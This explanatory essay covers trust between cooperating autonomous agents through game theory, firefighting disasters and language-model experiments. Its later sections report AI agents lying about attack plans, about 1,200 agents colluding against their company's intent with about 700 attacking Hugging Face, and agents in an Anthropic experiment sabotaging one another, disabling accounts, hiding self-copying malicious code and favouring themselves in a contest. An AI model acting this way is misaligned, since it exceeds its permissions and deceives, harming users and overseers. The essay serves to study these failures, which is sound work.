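# How Trust Breaks Down Between Cooperating Autonomous Agents Under Pressure

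## What trust between agents is, and what joint action asks of it

Two rescue robots reach a damaged building with someone trapped inside. One has scanned the ground floor with radar and reports that it is sound. The other is heavier, carries the lifting gear and has no radar. It must decide whether to drive in. The two robots can free the person together if the report is right, but if it is wrong, the heavier robot will fall through the floor and the rescue will end.

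Both robots are autonomous agents, systems that choose and carry out their own actions toward a goal without step-by-step human instruction. A language-model agent is an autonomous agent whose decisions come from a large language model that can use tools and send messages. The rescue is a joint action, one whose success depends on several agents each doing their part. An agent cooperates when it does its part and defects when it withholds it, whether for its own gain or its own safety. A robot that stays outside because it doubts the floor will hold has defected just as much as one that leaves for a better-paid job.

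### Trust as readiness to rely

Trust is readiness to rely on another agent when its failure or betrayal would be costly. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives a similar definition, which is standard in research on organisations: trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. Without vulnerability there can be cooperation but not trust, as when an employee works smoothly with a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish any foul play. An agent can also be predictable without being trusted. Employees who know that their boss always punishes the bearer of bad news will keep bad news to themselves.

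Asking an agent how much it trusts another is a poor way to find out. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of building trust between two copies of a model, such as friendly small talk or instructions describing a long partnership. They then measured trust with a psychological questionnaire, with investment games, and by checking whether the model would give up an opinion when its partner argued against it. Correlations between these kinds of measure ranged from weak to strongly negative, which is a good reason to define trust by what an agent is ready to do. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, and newer ones may be more consistent. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), for instance, measures trust by how often an agent verifies a teammate.

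Readiness to rely also involves more than judging a partner's character, because acting sensibly on that judgement is a separate skill. In the repeated negotiations of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language-model agents that kept explicit trust ratings of one another identified a covert adversary within a few games. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios with fixed odds and costs, so that the best choice at each of three steps could be computed. In one test, the model picks a contract for its partner. The basic contract is cheapest after the partner succeeds, and a contract with performance incentives is cheapest after it fails. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 bought the performance contract after a success and an outright guarantee after a failure. They were right to buy more protection after a failure, but they overpaid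 both times. GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally at all three steps in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so this fault is not inevitable in language models.

Distrust is an expectation that another agent will fail or do harm, which is different from having no information about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, philosophers broadly agree that one can neither trust nor distrust someone, and that declining to rely on a very busy colleague is not distrust. Teammates neither trust nor distrust a robot that joined an hour ago. How they treat it will depend on what Mayer and colleagues call propensity to trust, a general willingness to trust that exists before any evidence about the particular partner. If a team hesitates over a stranger, a test task or a look at the stranger's record may be enough, but if it distrusts a member, somebody has to deal with the reason for that distrust,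 whether or not the reason is good.

### Doubt about competence and doubt about motive

Suppose the floor gives way and the heavy robot is lost. The radar may have been out of calibration, or the scanning robot may have skipped half the floor because its operator is paid per building and wanted it to move on. The remaining robots should respond differently depending on which happened.

Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a robot that reads radar well may still drive badly. Benevolence is how much the trusted party wants to do good to the relying party, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the relying party finds acceptable. Each can vary independently. In their example, a would-be mentor has excellent skills and well-known integrity but no particular attachment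 to a junior employee, who might therefore hesitate to admit a mistake to the mentor.

Ability concerns competence, while benevolence and integrity both roughly concern motive. Other schemes make a similar distinction. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) draws on Malle and Ullman, who group people's ordinary notions of trust into performance trust (being reliable and capable) and moral trust (being sincere and ethical). *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026) describes a model by Castelfranchi and Falcone that includes competence and willingness, and adds predictability.

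Doubts about a partner's ability and doubts about its intentions call for different responses. A weak but honest partner fails where the work is hard. An easier task, a second sensor, some help or a spot check will all do good, and the partner has no reason to resist them. A partner that is working toward some other end can choose when to fail. It can behave well whenever it expects a check, and help may only give it more access. It works better to get the facts from a source the partner does not control, limit the damage it could do, and tell whoever is responsible. The benchmark in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scores AI agents on roughly this distinction. A good teammate notices when a colleague needs help and acts on it, but when a colleague falsifies a result, the good teammate reports the facts to the person accountable for that result. A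 team that mistakes one problem for the other either loses a willing member or keeps helping a saboteur.

Error counts do not always distinguish an honest adviser from a malicious one. In *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026), a language model judged whether an AI adviser was sabotaging a team of people answering trivia questions. An honest adviser does worse on harder questions. The model's instructions describe a malicious adviser as one that agrees with the team when everyone is right or everyone is wrong, but may back the wrong answer when members disagree, because its advice can then change the result. Two advisers could therefore have the same error rate but deserve opposite treatment because their errors occur in different situations.

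To doubt a machine's motive is to doubt that the ends its behaviour serves are compatible with the joint task. The machine need not have intentions for this doubt to make sense. The ends a robot's behaviour serves have at least three sources. Its instructions may put saving battery before anything else, its training may have rewarded finished reports more than accurate ones, and its operator may have interests of its own, such as the fee per building. One source can be at fault when another is not. For example, a well-trained agent may carry out hostile instructions, or an agent with a bad habit from training may receive harmless ones.

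Some philosophers would drop motive from the definition of trust. On Katherine Hawley's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, an agent is trustworthy in some respect if it behaves in accordance with its commitments, whatever its motive. To distrust an agent is then to not rely on it and to believe that it has a commitment it will not meet, so one can distrust a careless partner without imputing ill will. This account suits machines well, and engineers often take a similar approach. *A Factor Graph Model of Trust for a Collaborative Multi-Agent System* (Akbari, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) includes intentions in its definition of trust, but its robots, which negotiate a road crossing without signals, work from observable things such as the distance each vehicle keeps. Still, motive in the thin sense is useful because it helps to predict when the next failure will come.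 A robot serving a rival's interests is more likely to mislead on a valuable job than on a minor one, while a miscalibrated radar is equally likely to mislead on either.

### Three games and the situations they resemble

Whether a joint action lacks trust or something else depends on the payoffs. Game theory reduces the situation to a few choices and numbers, and three small games cover most cases.

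In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) explains that this argument depends only on the order of the four payoffs. Their sizes matter when the game repeats. Here 3 is more than 2.5, the average of 5 and 0, so two agents who always cooperate do better than two who take turns exploiting each other.

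In a single round of this game, trusting the partner does not help, because an agent that is certain its partner will cooperate still gains by defecting. Changing the payoffs could help, as could the prospect of meeting again. The usual examples are the arms budgets of rival states and the prices of two firms that share a market, and both are repeated games. Among software agents, a likely case is two agents that work for competing companies and use the same overloaded data service. Each gains by sending more requests, but if both do so, the service becomes extremely slow.

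The stag hunt looks similar but works quite differently. In the fable behind it, which comes from Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither hunter gains here by abandoning a partner who turns up, so the only reason to hunt hare is fear that the partner won't. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hunt stag. Hunting stag is then worth 4*p* on average and hunting hare is worth 3 for certain, so A should hunt stag only if *p* is above three quarters. At even odds, hunting stag is worth only 2 on average. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and it rises when the payoff for hunting stag alone is lower. Brian Skyrms, author of *The Stag Hunt*, notes that the tension between risk and mutual benefit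 remains under small changes, such as making hare hunting slightly better when the other hunter is after stag.

Two robots that must lift a slab together are in a stag hunt if each could instead search an outer room alone. So is any team with a common goal and a plan that fails when one member is missing. Cooperation is harder in larger teams. Suppose ten agents must all take part, with the payoffs above, and each thinks every other agent is 95 per cent likely to do so, independently of the rest. The chance that all nine others take part is about 63 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the sensible choice for each agent is the hare, even though it doesn't distrust any particular teammate.

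Letting the agents move in turn solves the stag hunt but not the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, once one robot is visibly waiting at the slab, the other does best by joining it, and the first robot can safely go ahead because it knows this. David Hume described a case like the prisoner's dilemma, in which two farmers have corn that ripens on successive days and each needs the other's help to harvest it. The farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help once the first harvest is in, so he doesn't help with the first, and both lose their crops.

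The trust game is a version of the farmers' problem played with money. In *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) gave $10 to each member of a pair of strangers. The first player could send any part of it to the second. The experimenters tripled whatever was sent, and the second player could then return as much or as little as they liked. If the first player sends all $10, the second holds $40, and any return of more than $10 but less than $30 leaves both better off than at the start. But a purely self-interested second player would return nothing, and a first player who foresaw this would send nothing. The pairs played only once, anonymously, and without contracts or any way to punish, so a first player who sent money could not be relying on repeat dealings, reputation or enforcement to get it back.

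EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary of the experiment, reports that 30 of the 32 first movers sent money, and that the average across all 32 was $5.16. On average they got back slightly less than they had sent, but individual results varied widely. Among the 28 second movers whose partners had sent more than a dollar, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and another twelve returned more than their partner had sent. The sums sent don't measure trust alone. Buyl and colleagues note that people sometimes send money in such games even when the other player is not allowed to return any, which looks like generosity.

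The heavy robot at the door is in the first mover's position. It risks its own safety, and the outcome depends on how carefully and honestly the other agent has done its work. An agent that pays before delivery, hands over a password, or runs another agent's code without reading it is in the same position. Only the first mover's step is an act of trust, while the second mover's part is to be trustworthy.

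One game is easily mistaken for another because the payoffs depend on who the agents work for. If a single operator wants the person out alive, the two robots at the slab are in a stag hunt, and good information about each other's plans may be all they need. If they have separate operators and there is a fee for each survivor found in the outer rooms, they may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where the same information doesn't change either robot's best choice.

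### Noise

The tables assume that an agent's choice takes effect and that its partner sees it correctly. Real agents face noise, which means errors that make an intended cooperative act fail or look like a defection. A robot might set off for the slab and stall, or it might arrive when dust has blinded the other robot's camera, which registers an empty spot. The stalled robot knows that it did not do its part, but the robot hidden by dust does not know that anything went wrong, so it and its partner hold different but honest records of the same event.

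Even rare errors add up over a long partnership. If two agents always mean to cooperate, but each act independently has a one in a hundred chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one apparent defection in a hundred rounds is about 87 per cent. Noise can also corrupt messages. If the scanning robot had sent "the floor is sound, except in the north corner", and the radio had cut out after "sound", the heavy robot would have fallen through the floor in that corner even though the scanning robot had told the truth.

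## How danger, deadlines and scarcity put trust under strain

At the next damaged building, the scanning robot reports that the floor is sound, and its whole report gets through. The heavy robot has worked with it before and estimates a 70 per cent chance that the report is right. Whether the heavy robot should drive in depends on that estimate and on what it would gain or lose. Both can change under pressure, which here means high stakes, short deadlines, scarce resources or ambiguous information, alone or together.

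### High stakes and the reliance threshold

Let *B* be the gain from relying on a partner whose work turns out to be sound, and *L* the loss if it turns out not to be, both compared with not relying at all. If *p* is the probability that the work is sound, relying is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is above zero only when

*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

Suppose freeing the trapped person is worth 10. If a fall would mean a loss of 10, the threshold is 10/20, or 0.5, and at 70 per cent the heavy robot should go in. If the building has a deep basement and a fall would mean a loss of 40, the threshold is 40/50, or 0.8, and the robot should stay out. The heavy robot should therefore rely on the scanning robot in the first building but not in the second, even though the scanning robot has done nothing wrong and nobody has learned anything new about it. The threshold of three quarters in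 the stag hunt comes from the same formula, because hunting stag with a willing partner gains 1 over hunting hare and hunting it alone loses 3.

The heavy robot still expects the floor to hold, so its refusal is not distrust. It may look like distrust to the scanning robot, which is not going in and has much less to lose. Reassurance would not help much, but a winch cable might. If the cable halved the loss from a fall, from 40 to 20, the threshold would drop to 20/30, about 0.67, and the heavy robot could go in without any more confidence in its partner.

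Higher stakes make reliance harder to justify when relying is the dangerous choice, but they can also lower the threshold when the danger lies in refusing. Suppose staying outside used to be harmless because a slower crew would eventually have reached the person, but now the person will die before that crew arrives, a loss of 20. Success is now 30 better than staying outside, up from 10. A fall is still 40 worse than staying outside, because the person dies either way. The threshold is now 40/70, about 0.57, so the robot should go in.

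### Deadlines and swift trust

A deadline limits how much an agent can find out before it has to choose. If the scanning robot is a newcomer, the heavy robot might put the chance that its report of a sound floor is right at only 60 per cent, below the threshold of 80 per cent. The heavy robot can test the floor by dropping a weight on a patch chosen at random. A sound floor always bears the weight, and an unsound one bears it half the time. If the floor passes one test, the chance that it is sound rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), which is 75 per cent. If it passes a second, the chance rises to about 86 per cent. The heavy robot therefore needs time for two tests before it can rely on an honest newcomer. With a lower threshold, a lack of time for testing can also lead the heavy robot to rely on a false report, which two tests would expose three times out of four.

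People who have just met often have to work together with no time to test one another, so they must judge each other quickly from whatever information they have. In *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, Meyerson, Weick and colleagues (1996) propose that categories matter more than individual evidence in such groups. For example, a surgeon who has never met the anaesthetist can rely on the hospital to employ competent anaesthetists. Meyerson and colleagues expect trust to form faster when people deal with each other through their roles, and to weaken when someone behaves inconsistently or the roles blur. They also expect swift trust to be more likely when members depend on each other moderately than when they depend on each other very little or very much.

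They expect trust to develop faster where workers are more vulnerable and the pool of labour is smaller. This seems to conflict with the reliance threshold, because greater vulnerability should mean a larger *L* and a higher threshold. The small pool may resolve the conflict. Someone with few other possible partners loses more by refusing to rely on one, and people in a small trade have a reason not to let each other down because they will probably meet again.

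Autonomous agents can use roles in the same way. A robot that arrives with a fire service's certificate for radar work should be trusted more than an unknown machine, provided that the certificate is hard to forge and the robot is doing radar work. If a teammate breaks down and the robot switches to another job as a result, the certificate is much less useful.

### The Mann Gulch fire

On 5 August 1949, fifteen smokejumpers (firefighters who parachute to remote fires) landed near a small fire in Mann Gulch, Montana. A ranger who had been fighting the fire alone joined them. Less than two hours later the fire overran the group, and 13 of the 16 men died. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick (1993) used Norman Maclean's book about the disaster, *Young Men and Fire*, to study how a small organisation falls apart.

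The men expected a "10:00 fire", one they would have under control by ten the next morning. Two things they saw supported this expectation. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, stopped to eat, and one of the crew took photographs. While Dodge ate, the crew headed towards the river under his second in command, as he had ordered. He rejoined them at about 5:40 p.m., then saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was coming at them from the direction of the river. He turned the crew around, led them uphill through tall dry grass and told them to drop their tools. As the fire gained on them, he lit another one in the grass ahead and told the men to lie down in the area it had burned, where there was little fuel left for the main fire, but nobody did. Dodge survived in the ashes, and two others escaped through a gap in the rocks near the top of the ridge. The official inquiry concluded that the men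 would have lived if they had followed Dodge into the burned area.

Weick argues that the crew had lost the roles that held it together. The men were relative strangers and hardly knew Dodge, so his authority came from his position as foreman. For a crucial period he had handed the lead to a man more used to passing on orders than giving them, which left nobody at the back of the line to repeat the orders and check that everyone understood. Then he told the men to throw away their tools, which were part of what made them firefighters. When he then told them to lie down in a fire, they thought he had "gone nuts". This account fits the later proposition that blurred roles weaken swift trust, but it is not an independent test, because Weick worked on both.

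The reliance threshold suggests the men should have obeyed, since they had little chance of outrunning the fire and therefore little to lose. But they had only seconds to see this. Rothermel (1993), in *Mann Gulch Fire*, reconstructed the fire's movement with mathematical models and estimated that it was 15 to 30 seconds away when Dodge lit the grass. Any men who stopped to watch him probably watched for no more than 15 seconds. Rothermel thinks most of the crew either believed they could outrun the fire or saw no alternative, and did not understand why Dodge was burning the grass. They doubted his judgement, but neither account suggests they thought he meant them harm.

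Some of the dead may never have disobeyed Dodge. Four got much farther up the gulch than the rest, and Rothermel's calculations suggest that they probably weren't with Dodge when he lit his fire. The two men who escaped over the ridge had also refused the order. The history is uncertain too, because Dodge died five years after the fire and Maclean interviewed the other two survivors only decades later. Mann Gulch is therefore better evidence that a leader cannot win trust for a strange order in fifteen seconds than that the crew lost its trust in Dodge.

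### Shorter futures

Pressure can also change how a partner behaves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prospect of later rounds can keep players from defecting, but danger and scarcity make those rounds less likely.

Take the payoffs from the first section: 3 each for cooperating together, 5 for defecting against a cooperator, and 1 each for defecting together. After every round there is a probability δ that the two agents will play again. Both follow a simple rule, which is to cooperate until the other defects and then defect for ever. If they both keep to it, each can expect a total of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

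3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

In the earlier example of two agents that work for competing companies and share a data service, each does better by holding back its requests if there is a 90 per cent chance of another round. If the service also has an even chance of shutting down for good after each round, the chance of another round falls to 45 per cent, the expected number of rounds falls from ten to fewer than two, and each agent does better by defecting. Each now has good reason to expect the other to defect, although neither has become greedier. Scarcity may also raise the reward for defecting. If taking everything while the other holds back is worth 9 instead of 5, holding back is worthwhile only if δ, the chance of another round, is at least (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or 0.75.

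A fixed deadline is even worse for trust. If both agents know which round is the last, neither can be punished later for defecting in it, so both defect. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. This argument assumes that both agents calculate perfectly and know this about each other.

The 0.5 condition also assumes permanent retaliation, which is harsh when there is noise, because agents then usually need to forgive some defections. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee cooperation either, because if both agents always defect, neither gains by changing strategy alone, however long they keep interacting.

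### Experiments with shared resources

A shared fishery combines several of these pressures. Each agent gains by taking more, all of them suffer if the fish run out, and the current stock determines how much future catch there is to protect. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a widely used simulation of this kind. Five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone caught, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. Starting from a full lake, the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. GovSim also has versions about grazing sheep and polluting a river.

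The best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs, and most of the others never managed it. Piatti and colleagues attributed most of the failures to the agents' inability to work out how their catches would affect the group in the long run. The agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and their failures show how easily miscalculation can be mistaken for selfishness.

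Piatti and colleagues also gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a sustainable pattern, then added a fifth that was told to care only about its own profit. Survival fell from eight of 15 runs to five (33.3 per cent), and the average agent's total catch almost halved. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. The size of the fall in survival is uncertain because there were only five runs in each of the three scenarios.

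In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) made one of four GovSim agents defect according to a plan that a separate model updated after every round. They tried six kinds of behaviour, including open greed, false promises, threats and panic buying, in which the agent grabs fish early because it fears that the others will do so first. When no agent defected, groups of GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini agents always survived all 12 rounds and never overfished, but with a defector they lasted an average of 6.0 and 5.2 rounds respectively. Greed and grabbing first did damage fastest, while panic buying and threats were in the middle of the ranking. Groups of Llama 3.3 70B agents survived only 20 per cent of the time even without a defector, and Mistral-7B groups collapsed after about a round with or without one.

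Collapse in this experiment does not show that trust broke down, because one greedy agent can empty the lake even if the other three trust one another completely. One of the greedy plans had the defector catch 25 tons a month. If the other three keep catching 10 tons each, as the successful GPT groups did on average, the total is 55 tons. The stock at the start of each month then falls from 100 to 90 to 70 to 30, and the lake is empty in the fourth month. The three could prevent this by catching only 8 tons each from the start, for a total of 49, but they would each be giving up 2 tons a month to make up for the defector's greed. The experiment also shows how much harm panic buying does, but not how often agents fall into it on their own, because the researchers scripted the fear.

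Scarcity varied in the next version of the fishery. Each of the five agents in Rehm's (2026) *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* needed 7 units of fish a round. An agent that fell short had to draw on its savings, and one that ran out left the game for good. In the governed runs, the agents could write laws as short computer programs, test them and pass them by majority vote. Rehm ran each of eight models from 2025 and 2026 five times in every condition. A run succeeded if the group reached the twelfth round without anyone starving, although the agents could vote to remove a member.

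| Setting | Sustainable catch per round, against a need of 35 | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain from laws under abundance is not statistically significant after Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons. The drop from the first row to the others is far larger, but partly because there was less room for mistakes.

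Under fatal scarcity, the lake could eventually feed only four agents. Removing one member early could have saved the rest, but the agents almost always voted down the exile laws they proposed. Across all three settings, only 1.6 per cent of the exile laws whose test run identified a victim passed, compared with 35.4 per cent of catch limits. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of 118 such exile laws would have removed at least two members at once, which was more than necessary. Even the agents these laws would have spared voted for them only 18 per cent of the time.

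Cooperation could fail even if the agents didn't suspect one another. With plenty of fish, all five benefited from restraint, but when the lake could feed only four, every plan that relied on fishing alone had a loser. Rehm also gave the group a reserve of 100 units, more than enough to cover a shortfall of 7 units a round for the whole game. The success rate rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and in ten of the 11 successful runs all five agents stayed. The reserve didn't help more often partly because the agents had to pass a law before sharing it, and they overfished about as much as before. Letting the models reason for longer also raised the success rate to 27.5 per cent, but the groups always succeeded by removing members.

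A partner's statements can also become less reliable when agents compete for resources. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, placed 20 GPT-5-mini agents in a game where each could build up industry and weapons, attack its neighbours and take their industrial capacity. Industry and weapons used up a shared environment, and everyone lost if it ran out. The agents could announce whom they would attack next, if anyone. When their instructions did not mention lying, 44 per cent of these announcements were false. The share rose to 65 per cent when the instructions allowed lying.

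Bhandary and colleagues counted an announcement as a lie whenever the agent's next action didn't match it, so an agent that honestly changed its plan would count as a liar. Most of the mismatches were threats that the agent did not carry out or attacks on a different target. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4 to 2 per cent of all announcements, although the share of peace promises they broke could be higher. Scarcity doesn't seem to have caused the false announcements, because the rates were similar whether the shared environment started large or somewhat smaller. Agents in this game had good reason to discount their neighbours' announcements, but the announcements were still useful. With them, the share of runs in which the environment ran out fell from 40 to 7 per cent, even though attacks became slightly more common and fewer individual agents survived.

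### When pressure draws agents together

In August 1985 the Butte fire, a wildfire in Idaho, trapped 73 firefighters for one to two hours. According to Rothermel, they lay under reflective shelters in large clearings that crews had prepared in advance, and followed their leaders from hotter places to cooler ones as the fire burned around them. They were badly frightened, but nobody ran. One firefighter pulled a bulldozer operator who had no survival training out of his machine and into a shelter. Only five people needed hospital treatment, and investigators estimated that at least 60 would have died without the clearings and shelters.

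The Butte crews held together in a fire more intense than the grass fire at Mann Gulch. They had trained for being trapped, knew what the shelters were for, and had working radios, whereas the radio at Mann Gulch had broken in the parachute drop. Before anyone had to decide whether to obey, this training and equipment had made each firefighter more confident that following orders would work. Even at Mann Gulch, the two men who escaped over the ridge stayed together, and when one collapsed from exhaustion, the other got him moving again.

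Scarcity sometimes also makes language-model agents less selfish. In a separate test, Rehm asked them to vote on a fixed law that would remove one named agent. When the law named the voter, agents voted for it 4 per cent of the time under abundance, 8 per cent under duress and 34 per cent under fatal scarcity, where leaving might save the others. Adding one sentence about duty to the community raised support to 91 per cent under fatal scarcity, and adding one about self-interest cut it to 2.5 per cent. In one set of very scarce runs by Bhandary and colleagues, attacks fell from 284 to 223 per run when the agents could see how little of the shared environment was left, though the environment still ran out every time.

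During a hard cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents began pooling their work, although the company had meant to keep them apart. Many were stuck on impossible tasks. About 700 joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some agents risked or ended their own runs to get information for the others. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, the agents recruited for these sacrifices included some that were near the end of their runs or that the group believed had already spoiled their chances. For an agent that expects to fail anyway, *L* is close to zero, so it risks little by relying on almost any other agent.

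## How agents come to read accidents as hostile intent

An agent can have good reason not to rely on a partner it thinks well of, as the heavy robot did above the deep basement. Suspicion usually starts with an event that has more than one explanation. A software agent returns to a file it finished and finds that another agent has overwritten it. The other agent may have saved its own work in the wrong folder, or it may be trying to wreck the job. The first agent can't observe the other's motive, so it has to infer one from what happened to the file.

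### From an event to a motive

Bayes' rule determines how much an event should change a belief. Each possible explanation has a prior, which is its probability before the event, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the event if that explanation is true. An explanation's probability after the event is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products for all possible explanations.

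Suppose that 5 per cent of peers are hostile and the rest are innocent. On any given day a hostile peer overwrites the agent's work with probability 0.9, and an innocent one does so by accident with probability 0.1. After one overwritten file, the probability that the peer is hostile is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.14,

or about 32 per cent. The event is nine times as likely to come from a hostile peer as from an innocent one, but innocent peers are so much more common that an accident is still the better guess.

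The next day it happens again. If the agent treats the two events as independent, it squares both likelihoods, and the probability of hostility becomes

(0.05 × 0.81) / (0.05 × 0.81 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0405 / 0.05,

or 81 per cent. The agent now has a probable saboteur on its hands, on the strength of two lost files.

The jump from 32 to 81 per cent depends on accidents being independent, and often they are not. An innocent peer whose script saves to the wrong folder will probably do the same thing the next time it runs. If one accident makes a second 90 per cent likely, the second file provides no evidence about motive, and the suspicion should stay at 32 per cent. If one accident makes a second 50 per cent likely, the suspicion should rise to 46 per cent. Faults in shared systems tend to persist until someone fixes them, so an agent that treats every repetition as new evidence will wrongly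 judge many innocent peers to be hostile.

### The missing explanation

Besides being hostile or making an accidental change, the peer may have its own orders to change the same file. Such a peer means no harm, but it will overwrite the file as reliably as a saboteur would. We give this explanation a prior of 10 per cent, taken from the share of the innocent peers, and a likelihood of 0.9 per event. If we again treat the events as independent, the probabilities change as follows.

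| Explanation | Before | After one event | After two events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile peer | 5% | 20% | 31% |
| Peer with conflicting orders | 10% | 41% | 62% |
| Innocent peer, accident | 85% | 39% | 7% |

On the same evidence of two lost files, the probability of hostility has fallen from 81 per cent to about 31, and conflicting orders are now twice as probable as hostility. The agent that arrived at 81 per cent calculated correctly but left out this explanation. Because accidents explain two lost files badly, it assigned most of the probability to hostility. A missing hypothesis can therefore make an agent distrustful even if it has no particular tendency to think ill of others.

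More lost files would not correct the error. After a third, the agent with only two explanations would be 97 per cent sure of hostility. The agent with three would still think conflicting orders twice as probable as hostility, because both kinds of peer overwrite files equally often. It needs a different kind of evidence, which it could get by asking the peer. Suppose a peer with conflicting orders would say so 80 per cent of the time, a hostile peer would invent such orders 20 per cent of the time, and an innocent peer would never mention any. If the peer says it has conflicting orders, the probability of hostility after two lost files falls from 31 to 11 per cent.

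Whether the agent can safely ask before acting depends on the stakes and the deadline. Suppose locking out a harmless peer does 10 units of harm, and leaving a hostile one free to act does 40. Locking the peer out is then the better choice if the probability of hostility is above 10/50, or 20 per cent. An agent that has to decide at once should therefore lock the peer out at 31 per cent, even though it thinks conflicting orders are more likely, but not at 11 per cent. A short deadline can thus lead an agent to take hostile action against a peer it thinks is probably not hostile.

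### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, deliberately set up a conflict of this kind in an experiment described in its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Researchers started three copies of the same model on separate virtual machines and told each to migrate the same backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) from Python, one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. The backend was on a fourth machine that all three could reach, and at first none of the agents knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes for each model and watched each episode for up to four hours.

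An agent in this position could install its new version and later find a different one running instead. All the models quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage everyone else's, and the sabotage grew more aggressive as the runs went on. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that kept finding and shutting down rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Some of the code could copy itself.

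Anthropic sorted the conflicts into four groups by how they ended. Some ended by force, when one agent revoked the others' access. Some ended in passivity, when all but one agent refused to go on. Others ended in a truce, which required all three agents to agree, and the rest were still unsettled when time ran out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98 per cent of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

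That figure describes how the runs ended, and many of the truces followed forceful action. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and made peace. Anthropic counts such runs as truces, although the locked-out agents lost working time. It also notes that the Mythos models often locked out their peers before resolving anything, and that more capable models can take forceful action faster.

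The agents reached truces when they managed to communicate their goals and recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions. In the worked example's terms, they had added the missing explanation. Many then apologised in files or in the notes attached to their code changes, removed their malicious programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent that had hidden a program from the others wrote: "My peers have behaved with integrity."

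Anthropic suspects that successful self-coordination has two components. The first is consistently considering other agents' knowledge and goals, predicting their reactions, and using those predictions to choose actions. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals, and they spiralled into the worst behaviour. The second is the judgement to stop when a situation is ambiguous and either defer to a human or resolve the conflict another way. This conflicts with the independence that makes agents useful, because users also want them to get past obstacles without asking for help each time.

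Some truces resolved the conflict badly. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the three languages. In one of these runs, the Rust agent had proposed the contest expecting Rust to win, and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing measurements that favored it. The other two agents lost and gave up the backend. As the blog post *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out, the instructions from two of the three users went unfulfilled. The agents understood that the orders conflicted, but they had no authority to decide whose orders should win.

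The same post warns against using the 98 per cent figure to estimate what happens in ordinary use, because the researchers supplied both the contradictory tasks and the administrator access that made the sabotage possible. All the models also came from one family. The experiment provides evidence about how such conflicts develop once they start, but very little about how common they are.

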